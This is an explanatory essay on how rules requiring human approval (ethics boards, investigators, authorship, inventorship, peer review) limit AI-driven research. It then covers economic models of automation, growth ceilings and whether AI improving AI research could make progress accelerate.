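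ICH E6(R3), an international guideline on clinical trials, has applied in the European Union since July 2025, and the FDA published it as non-binding guidance that September. It lets investigators delegate tasks, but they remain responsible and must supervise whoever does the work. It also encourages sponsors to focus their checks on the greatest risks to participants and to the reliability of the results. An investigator could apparently let AI prepare the trial's records under this guideline, but she would still be responsible for any errors in them.

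The EU's clinical trials regulation is more specific about who must be involved. An investigator must be a doctor or belong to another profession that national law accepts for the role. A qualified member of the team must interview each volunteer, and both must sign the consent form. National authorities have 45 days to assess the main part of a valid application and five more to announce a decision, with extra time if they ask questions. At least one layperson must take part in the assessment. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed shortening some of these periods.

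### Authors and inventors

Medical journals generally follow the rules of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), which require every author to have contributed substantially to the research, helped to write or critically revise the paper, approved the final version and agreed to answer for the work. The committee says chatbots can't be authors because they can't be responsible for a paper's accuracy and originality. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals in all fields, adds that AI can't declare a conflict of interest or manage copyright. *Nature*, *Science* and the preprint site arXiv also refuse to list AI as an author.

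The ICMJE's authorship criteria require a substantial contribution to the research as well as approval of the paper. A scientist who only reads and approves a paper for which AI did all the research has arguably not made that contribution, so applying the criteria strictly could leave a fully automated study with no eligible author.

Most journals let authors use AI if they disclose it. Jackson, Williams and colleagues (2026) announced in *AI policies for authors, reviewers, and editors* that two medical journals, *JCI* and *JCI Insight*, now require a statement about AI in every paper. Authors face no penalty for using AI, but they must verify what it produces. The journals still prohibit their reviewers from using it.

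Patent law is stricter. Stephen Thaler, an American computer scientist, tried to patent inventions that he said his AI system DABUS had made on its own. In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), a US appeals court ruled that only a human being can be an inventor under the Patent Act. The UK Supreme Court reached the same conclusion about British law in 2023. Neither court ruled out patents for people who invent something with AI's help.

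The US Patent Office replaced its guidance on AI-assisted inventions in November 2025. It now treats AI as a tool, like laboratory equipment, and asks whether a person *conceived* the invention, that is, formed a definite and permanent idea of the complete invention in their mind. If scientists asked AI for "a gene therapy for this disease" and it returned a finished design, perhaps no person conceived the invention. The scientists could spend another hundred hours coming to understand the design without becoming its inventors. The Patent Office normally presumes that applicants have named the right inventors, so the problem may surface only when a competitor challenges the patent in court.

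### What each requirement costs

The requirements take up very different amounts of human time, and different bodies have the power to change them:

| Requirement | Main cost | Who could change it |
|---|---|---|
| University's signature on a grant application | Minutes | NIH |
| Investigator's assurance | Minutes to sign, hours to check | NIH |
| Peer review of NIH grants | Hours of expert reading | NIH for the number of critiques and the AI ban; the review group itself needs a change in regulation |
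| Animal, biosafety and ethics committees | Hours of reading and a wait for the next meeting | Government for the basic requirements; institutions for the number of committees and meetings |
| Investigator's supervision of a trial | Hours throughout the trial | US and EU lawmakers and regulators |
| FDA's 30 days | Waiting | Congress |
| Human authors | Contributing to the research and checking the paper | Journals |
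| Human inventor | Conceiving the invention | Legislatures |

Requiring a scientist's signature limits research mainly through the time she needs to read and understand the work. If she works 1,800 hours a year and must spend 10 hours on each project, she can take responsibility for 180 projects a year, however many AI researchers there are. If each project used to take her the whole year, she can still oversee 180 times as many as before, so the limit matters only once AI can do more than 99% of the work. An assistant that lets her check a project equally well in 5 hours doubles the limit to 360.

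Other rules may limit her much earlier. NIH accepts only six applications a year from each investigator, so submitting 180 would take 30 investigators. One grant can pay for several projects, but reading faster would not let her submit more applications than the cap allows.

Committees limit how many studies the whole university can approve. If an ethics board meets once a month and can consider 15 studies each time, it can approve at most 180 a year. Twenty scientists who could each supervise 180 projects would have to share those 180 approvals. Even when the board has spare capacity, a study waits about two weeks on average for the next meeting. The university could hold meetings more often or set up a second board, but it would have to find more members.

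The FDA's 30-day wait takes none of the team's working time, and a thousand sponsors can wait at the same time, so it delays each trial without limiting how many can start in a year. The delay would matter a great deal to a project that needed a new application after every short experiment, but it is small compared with the years that trials take.

### Why keep a person responsible?

Unlike an AI system, a responsible person has a career and savings to protect. If UKRI upholds an allegation of misconduct, it can remove a researcher from a project and bar them from applying again, even indefinitely. An AI's developer could be liable for the AI's mistakes, but the developer usually knows much less about a particular experiment than the scientist in charge.

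American misconduct rules also depend on what a person knew. Mondaq's *ORI's Guidance On AI Misconduct* explains that misconduct must be intentional, knowing or reckless, and must depart significantly from accepted practice. It describes August 2026 guidance from the Office of Research Integrity (ORI), which oversees misconduct cases in federally funded health research. Researchers must disclose their use of AI and verify all results, and disclosure alone doesn't protect them. NSF has extended its definition of misconduct to include fabrication, falsification and plagiarism committed through AI tools, which removes another possible excuse.

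Someone who only supervises can be liable too. *Long-Awaited Changes to Research Misconduct Rules Have Arrived* quotes a 2018 ruling, under an earlier version of the federal rules, that an investigator or author could be guilty of misconduct merely for "recklessly" permitting false material. The person who signs therefore has a strong reason to read the material before signing.

Consent is a separate reason to require human approval. A volunteer who accepts the risks of a gene therapy relies on promises, for example that she can leave at any time and that someone will stop the treatment if it harms her. She needs a person or an organisation that she can hold to those promises. There is little reason to forbid AI from helping to explain the trial, which it might do more patiently and clearly than a busy doctor.

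The argument from trust is mostly about protecting the ideas that scientists share with reviewers, which a competitor could use. Jackson and colleagues object even to AI run on a private computer, because the manuscript could influence what the AI later produces for the reviewer's own research, and because the journal can't check which system the reviewer used. These are good reasons to be careful with today's tools, but they are much weaker objections to a system that the journal runs itself and that stores nothing after each review.

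People can also notice errors that AI misses, as many reviewers reported in the AAAI conference's trial. This is a reason to keep human reviewers alongside AI, which found problems that people might have missed.

### Which rules could go?

Jake Michaelson, a psychiatric geneticist at the University of Iowa, called NIH's ban on using AI for peer review a "technophobic retreat". In STM Publishing News' *Science funding agencies say no to using AI for peer review*, he predicted that AI would eventually do the first round of review and human experts would supplement it. He said in 2023 that he would rather have his proposals reviewed by ChatGPT-4 than by a lazy person, and the models have become far better since then.

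ARPA-H, an American agency that funds ambitious health research, is testing secure language models that summarise proposals for one of its programmes. Under its *Use of AI tools in IGoR proposal reviews*, people remain responsible for every evaluation and decision. The summaries could save hours of reading, but a reviewer who reads only the summary won't know what it left out.

UKRI plans to run AI on old applications and compare its conclusions with the decisions people made. The trial puts no applicant at risk, but it can't fully show whether AI judges applications well. When AI disagrees with a past decision, either could be wrong. UKRI can check how the funded projects turned out, but not what the rejected ones would have achieved. A stronger test would fund a few projects that only the AI favoured and a few that only the human panel favoured, then have experts assess the results without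 knowing who had favoured each project.

Institutions can change their own rules sooner. At the University of California, San Francisco, investigators must make an additional certification about their NIH applications during the university's approval process, according to its *NOT-OD-25-132 AI and Submission Limits Guidance for NIH Applications*. ORI doesn't require institutions to have policies on generative AI, though it thinks they can help in misconduct cases. A university that requires a department head and a dean to approve every application could drop both approvals without consulting the federal government, as long as its authorized representative still signs.

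The case for relaxing a rule that requires human approval is strongest where mistakes do little harm and someone can correct them. An AI that misranks a small grant application wastes some money, but an ethics board that wrongly approves a trial can get someone killed. Even a very good record on past applications wouldn't show how well an AI would handle an unfamiliar danger.

### Signing without reading

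Rules that require a person can fail even if everyone obeys them. Suppose the scientist who can properly check 180 projects a year is asked to sign for 1,000. She now has 1.8 hours for each instead of 10. If 5% of projects contain a serious error, and she catches 80% of the errors in 10 hours but only 30% in 1.8, the results change like this:

| | 180 projects | 1,000 projects |
|---|---|---|
| Projects with a serious error | 9 | 50 |
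| Errors she catches | 7 | 15 |
| Faulty projects she approves | 2 | 35 |
| Faulty share of approved projects | 1% | 4% |

The signatures look identical in both cases. At the software company that tripled its pull requests, people similarly commented on a much smaller share of the code. The scientist is also worse off, because she is legally responsible for errors she had no time to find. The university might like this arrangement, since it gets more projects and can blame her for the errors.

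She would do better to divide her time by risk. If she spends 10 hours on each of the 100 most dangerous projects, she has 800 hours left, or 53 minutes for each of the others. Suppose half the errors are in the dangerous group, and she catches 80% of those and 20% of the rest. She then catches 25 errors instead of 15, including most of the ones that could do serious harm. This depends on someone identifying the dangerous projects correctly, and AI could help with that.

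A university can test whether the people who sign documents still read them. It could insert deliberate errors into some of the documents, record how many the signers catch, and tell them afterwards. If they miss most of the errors, the university should give them fewer projects or stop treating their signatures as a check.

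## What happens as the last tasks are automated?

For decades, rules may require humans to do some tasks, but AI is taking over others every year. Research input would have a fixed ceiling if the automated share stayed at 90%, but the ceiling rises with the share. If the share keeps rising, human labour may stop limiting research.

For a given σ, every tenfold cut in the human-only share multiplies the ceiling by the same factor, 10^(1/(1−σ)). The factor is 10 with fixed proportions, about 27 at σ = 0.3 and 100 at σ = 0.5. Cutting the human-only share from 1% to 0.1% therefore multiplies the ceiling by as much as cutting it from 10% to 1%, although it automates only a tenth as many tasks. In both cases, people can spend ten times as many hours on each remaining task.

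An organisation gets near its ceiling only if it has enough AI labour. At σ = 0.5, an organisation with 1,000 people would need this much to get halfway there:

| Human-only share | Ceiling (effective researchers) | AI labour needed for half of it (researchers) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100,000 | 81,000 |
| 1% | 10 million | 9.8 million |
| 0.1% | 1 billion | 998 million |

Each tenfold cut in human-only tasks requires roughly a hundred times as much AI labour. If AI labour is worth only a million researchers, automating the last 1% of tasks would raise the total from 926,000 to 1,001,000 effective researchers. Cheaper AI or more computers would then help far more.

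### Steady automation and steady growth

Machines have been taking over human tasks for centuries, yet economic growth in the United States has been fairly stable. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones showed in 2017 how both can be true. Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, who build on that model in *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026), point out that the only change in the 2017 version is that machines take over more tasks, while neither people nor machines get better at any task.

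Suppose machines take over 1% of the remaining human tasks every year. People concentrate on fewer tasks, and output per person grows by 1%/(1 − σ) a year, or 2% at σ = 0.5, as long as investment keeps up with output. After 69 years, people do half as many tasks and each person produces four times as much. Machines take over fewer tasks each year, but always the same fraction of what is left, so growth stays at 2%.

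Growth speeds up only if machines take over a rising fraction of the remaining tasks each year. The 2017 model also allows explosive growth if AI fully automates the production of both goods and ideas.

### Two calibrations and three endings

Jones and Tonetti estimated the pace of automation by asking ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in several industries and estimate how far each was automated in different years. By this measurement, which they call "heroic", the automated share for American private business as a whole rose from 33% in 1950 to 81% in 2023, so the human-only share shrank by about 1.7% a year.

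They also assume that the tasks machines take over next use at least as much labour, on average, as the other tasks people still do. Their reason is Moravec's paradox, the observation that machines tend to be good at what people find hard, such as chess, and bad at what people find easy, such as walking. Tasks that people find hard take a lot of labour, so automating them frees many hours. If machines took over the quick and easy tasks first, automation would explain less of past growth.

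With this assumption and σ = 0.3, Jones and Tonetti find that machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. If automation had stopped in 1950, the economy would have lost at least 87% of its later productivity growth, even if machines had kept improving at the tasks they already did. But if the true rate of automation was half of ChatGPT's estimate, the 3.6-point figure falls to 0.1.

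The low value of σ makes human tasks a very strong constraint. Infinitely productive machines for tasks that make up a third of the economy would raise output by less than a fifth at σ = 0.3, but would more than triple it at σ = 0.75. As evidence that σ is below 1, Jones and Tonetti note that computers' share of business income has fallen from about 4.3% to 3.0% since 2000, although computing power has grown enormously.

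To look ahead, Jones and Tonetti let new ideas improve machines, and let better machines help to produce new ideas. In one calibration, machines improve as they have in private business generally. In the other, all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry, and automation starts at 4% of the remaining tasks a year. Each calibration has three possible endings:

| Tasks that stay human | Machines improve as in the past | All machines improve as in the computer industry |
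|---|---|---|
| 3% forever | Growth rises for about 75 years, and eventually falls towards 0.5% | Growth first accelerates, and eventually falls towards 0.5% |
| A share that shrinks towards zero | Growth reaches 2.5% in 2075 and approaches 19% in the very long run | Growth is almost 10% in 2040, and income becomes infinite around 2060 |
| None after a certain date | Growth looks the same for about 75 years, then explodes | Income becomes infinite around 2060 |

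No real economy can have infinite income, so this result means growth would keep accelerating until something outside the model stopped it. If machines improve as they have in the past, income per person in 2060 is only 13% higher than if growth had stayed constant. Growth over the next 75 years would also give us almost no evidence about which ending to expect.

When the human share shrinks towards zero, the outcome depends on a number Φ, which measures how strongly growth feeds back on itself. Jones and Tonetti estimate it as

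Φ ≈ (people's yearly improvement + automation rate/(1 − σ)) / yearly growth of total output

Growth settles at a steady rate if Φ is below 1 and explodes if it is above 1. With people improving by 0.5% a year and output growing by 3%, Φ is about 1 at an automation rate of 1.7% and about 2 at 4%. The estimate of Φ for private business is so close to 1 that small changes in the inputs matter. Using σ = 0.5 would raise Φ to about 1.3, while halving the automation rate would lower it to about 0.6. Even with Φ = 1.3, growth in a simplified version of the model would take more than 150 years to explode from a starting rate of 2%.

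These numbers are preliminary. In the abstract that Marginal Revolution's *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026) reproduced in February, machines improved at least 5 percentage points faster than people. In the March version, the gap is at least 3 percentage points across all the sectors it covers. According to Bayesian Investor's July blog post *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a later version uses σ = 0.2, and growth in its fastest scenario reaches 13% by 2040.

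### Is past automation a good guide?

Many people who work on AI expect much faster growth than this. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) attributes the disagreement mainly to economists treating weak links as a serious constraint.

The blog Bayesian Investor accepts that weak links matter but expects people to stop being the weak links soon. Jones and Tonetti give examples of tasks that seem likely to need people for at least several decades, such as rewiring a renovated building or looking after a confused patient with dementia at night. The blog predicts that by about 2030 AI and robots will be more productive than people at whichever of these tasks economic growth requires, and that growth will be at least 30% by 2040. If machines do all the tasks that growth requires, it no longer matters how well other tasks can replace human ones. Shortages of other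 inputs, such as energy, would then limit growth.

This disagreement is largely about the speed of automation. Bayesian Investor thinks Jones and Tonetti's model would produce similarly fast growth if automation were faster, and points out that their data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from general-purpose AI.

Jones and Tonetti have good reasons to start from the historical rate. It covers seven decades in which computers improved enormously and people still kept many tasks. Moravec's paradox also suggests that the remaining tasks are unusually hard for machines. However, the paradox only helps predict the order in which machines take over tasks, and they could still take over the remaining ones quickly.

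The evidence for a sudden change comes mainly from computer work. Tadepalli's method, applied to METR's time horizons, implies that the human-only share of such work is shrinking by more than 90% a year, compared with 1.7% a year in the whole economy. Bayesian Investor expects similar progress in physical tasks, but a model's ability to write software for 16 hours doesn't show that it can do physical work such as rewiring a house. It should be easy to tell by 2030 whether the change is sudden or gradual, because at the historical rate people would still do about 17% of the tasks on Jones and Tonetti's list, down from 19% in 2023.

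### When AI research improves AI

Faster progress in AI research can improve the AI that does the research. Tadepalli asks when this would make progress keep accelerating even if a company got no more computing power and no more people. His model gives two conditions, and both must hold:

- AI must take over human tasks fast enough.
- AI must become cheaper to run fast enough on the tasks it can already do.

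If AI gets cheaper but doesn't learn new tasks, the tasks only humans can do eventually limit the pace of research. AI labour becomes the limit instead if AI learns new tasks without getting cheaper, because the company has to spread the same amount of labour over more tasks.

"Fast enough" means fast enough to make up for ideas getting harder to find. Tadepalli measures this by what happens when the total amount of research ever done doubles. If the AI labour that the company's computers can supply also doubles, the *efficiency returns* are 1, and progress can continue at a steady pace. If it more than doubles, the returns are above 1, and progress can accelerate. The *capability returns* are the number of times the ceiling doubles over the same period.

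He estimates efficiency returns of 1.07, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52. AI has been getting about 2.5 times as efficient each year, barely outpacing research staff, which has grown about 2.4-fold. His best efficiency data come from the falling cost of reaching a given score on a test of graduate-level science questions, but they cover few models and a short period.

His central estimate for capability returns is 3.45, with an interval of 0.60 to 8.22. At that value, each doubling of total research shrinks the human-only share by a factor of about 2.5, which raises the ceiling about elevenfold. The median in his simulations is lower, at 2.01, mainly because he allows two inputs to fall further below their central values than to rise above them. These inputs are σ and the share of the remaining work that each doubling of the time horizon automates.

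Both returns exceed 1 in 49% of Tadepalli's 200,000 simulations. In another 37%, AI takes over tasks fast enough but its efficiency improves too slowly. Tadepalli warns that 49% isn't the probability of an explosion, because he chose the input ranges to cover the published evidence. He is more confident that efficiency is the more likely obstacle, since its returns are the lower of the two in 80% of simulations. An explosion occurs in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

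The model leaves out limits on computing power for experiments, which could stop an acceleration even if both conditions held. It also doesn't separately count the benefit of AI choosing better research directions than the best people can, which could make an acceleration more likely.

### Is the feedback strong enough today?

Cunningham and colleagues ask a similar question but measure the whole feedback loop at once. Better AI raises research effort, more research effort makes algorithms more efficient, and more efficient algorithms produce better AI. Progress sustains its own acceleration if

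[ε(Ȧ,R) / (1 − ε(Ȧ,A))] × ε(R,C) × ε(C,A) > 1

Here A is the efficiency of AI algorithms, Ȧ is the rate at which researchers improve them, R is research effort and C is AI's capabilities. The symbol ε(R,C) is the percentage by which research effort rises when capabilities rise by 1%, and the other ε terms are defined the same way. The condition multiplies the long-run gain in efficiency from more research by the gain in research from better AI and by the improvement in AI from greater efficiency.

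Cunningham and colleagues set the first factor to 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They measure AI with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks, and on their scale the last factor is about 6.5. The middle factor therefore has to be above 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that one more point on the index must raise research effort by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to 4.8 made its research 15% more productive.

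The actual gain seems to have been smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, it was not clear that AI made engineers more productive. Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold gain. Spread evenly over the 16 points, that gain is about 9% per point, which is too little to sustain an acceleration.

Cunningham and colleagues call this a rough calculation and believe the fourfold figure is very likely too high. If the true gain was twofold, each point added only about 4% to productivity. But they also think the gain per point has been rising. If productivity rose to 1.5 times its starting level over the first eight points and to 4 times its starting level over the next eight, each point would have added about 5% at first and about 13% later, which is close to the threshold.

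The threshold is uncertain too. Estimates of how fast algorithms improve range up to tenfold a year. At that rate, with the other values unchanged, the threshold would drop to about 7%, below the estimated 9%. But OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If research inputs are now growing much faster than before, the threshold would be higher than 15%.

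### Why the two papers can both be right

The two papers use similar values for the returns to research. Tadepalli's efficiency returns are 1.07, and Cunningham and colleagues use 1 for the first factor. Both numbers measure progress in AI's efficiency relative to growth in research inputs. The papers differ mainly in how much research gains from better AI.

At 9% per point, doubling the efficiency of AI algorithms raises research effort by only about half, but research effort would have to double for the acceleration to sustain itself. In Tadepalli's model, doubling AI's efficiency doubles AI labour. If AI keeps taking over tasks quickly enough, AI labour eventually makes up nearly all research labour, so doubling AI's efficiency almost doubles research effort.

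People still do a substantial share of research. If a company has 1,000 human researchers and AI labour equivalent to 250 more, doubling the AI labour raises the effective number of researchers by at most 20%, from 1,250 to 1,500. Doubling it would have a much larger effect once AI supplied most of the labour. Feedback that is too weak to sustain an acceleration today could therefore become strong enough later.

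The papers also measure different kinds of efficiency. Tadepalli looks at how much computing power AI needs to do a task, because this determines how many AI researchers a company can run. Cunningham and colleagues look at how much computing power it takes to train a model with given capabilities. The two can improve at different rates.

### What could keep some tasks human?

Researchers may create new human tasks as AI takes over old ones. Jones and Tonetti avoid this problem by fixing the list of tasks and treating inventions as new ways to do them. Tilling soil, for example, is one task that farmers have done by hand, with an ox and plough, and with a satellite-guided tractor. Supervising a thousand AI agents is harder to describe as a new way of doing an old task.

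When tasks are complements, each essential task added to people's work can delay the rest. Suppose AI could cut the human-only share from 10% to 5%, but supervising it adds human work equal to 2% of the original hours. At σ = 0.5, the ceiling would be about 200 times the human workforce instead of 400. The actual loss would often be smaller, because laboratories can drop supervision that isn't worth the time.

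People may also want to keep some decisions for themselves, such as which diseases to study first. How much this limits research depends on the share of research hours these decisions take. If they took only 0.1% of the hours before automation, research input could rise a thousandfold even if tasks must be done in fixed proportions, and most organisations would run out of AI labour long before reaching that limit.

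Tasks without quick feedback may be the hardest to automate. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help more with work that takes few resources to check, such as making models run faster, than with work that takes many, such as designing new model architectures. This could produce a "growth spurt" that ends when the easy improvements run out. If two necessary processes each use half of the computing power and AI reduces one's use to zero, the total needed only halves. Similarly, a program that already uses half of its chip's capacity can get at most twice as fast.

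### What could remove them suddenly?

In both Tadepalli's model and Jones and Tonetti's, the share of tasks done by people falls gradually. But many of the remaining tasks may require the same ability, one that AI still lacks. Suppose people still do 10% of an organisation's tasks, and nine-tenths of these need judgement about problems that no computer can score. If a new model learned such judgement, the human-only share could fall to 1% with a single release. At σ = 0.5, the organisation with 1,000 people and AI labour equivalent to a million more would go from 92,500 effective researchers to 926,000, once its people had moved to the remaining tasks.

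Cunningham and colleagues suggest a way this could happen. An AI system that is good only at improving benchmark scores might discover algorithms that let models learn from much less data and keep learning while people use them. Progress on narrow tasks would then quickly spread to other tasks. Physical tasks would probably change more slowly, because companies would have to build and install robots even after the software was ready.

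Automating every task would not guarantee a lasting acceleration. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine more intelligent than any person could design even better machines, so there would "unquestionably be an intelligence explosion". Cunningham and colleagues reply that the explosion may not follow if ideas get harder to find or something else becomes a bottleneck. To keep accelerating without more computers, a fully automated company would have to improve AI's efficiency faster than new ideas became harder to find.

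### Sciences that do not improve AI

The ceiling and the limit on AI labour apply to cell biology as well as to AI research. The conditions for a self-sustaining acceleration don't apply to cell biology, because a discovery about cells doesn't make AI cheaper to run. Biologists get better AI from companies that improve it for other reasons.

Biology could still speed up a great deal. If AI and robots took over 10% of the remaining human tasks each year, the ceiling on a laboratory's research input would rise by about 23% a year at σ = 0.5. With enough AI labour, research input could grow nearly that fast for as long as the automation continued. This growth would be steady rather than explosive, and if ideas in biology kept getting harder to find, discoveries would grow more slowly than research input.

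An explosion in AI research might also do little for biology. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful in the rest of the economy. They think narrow capabilities are more likely to accelerate in the near term, which could bring breakthroughs in mathematics and computational chemistry while messier fields move slowly. If AI could do only 30% of the tasks in a biology laboratory, the effective workforce at σ = 0.5 could be at most about twice the human one, even if the AI became a thousand times cheaper.

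Some sciences are only partly inside the feedback loop. Better chips or cheaper energy would let AI companies run more AI researchers, and a successful drug could eventually help pay for more computers by making the economy richer. Cunningham and colleagues expect these economic effects to be slower than the direct ones and leave them out of their calculation.
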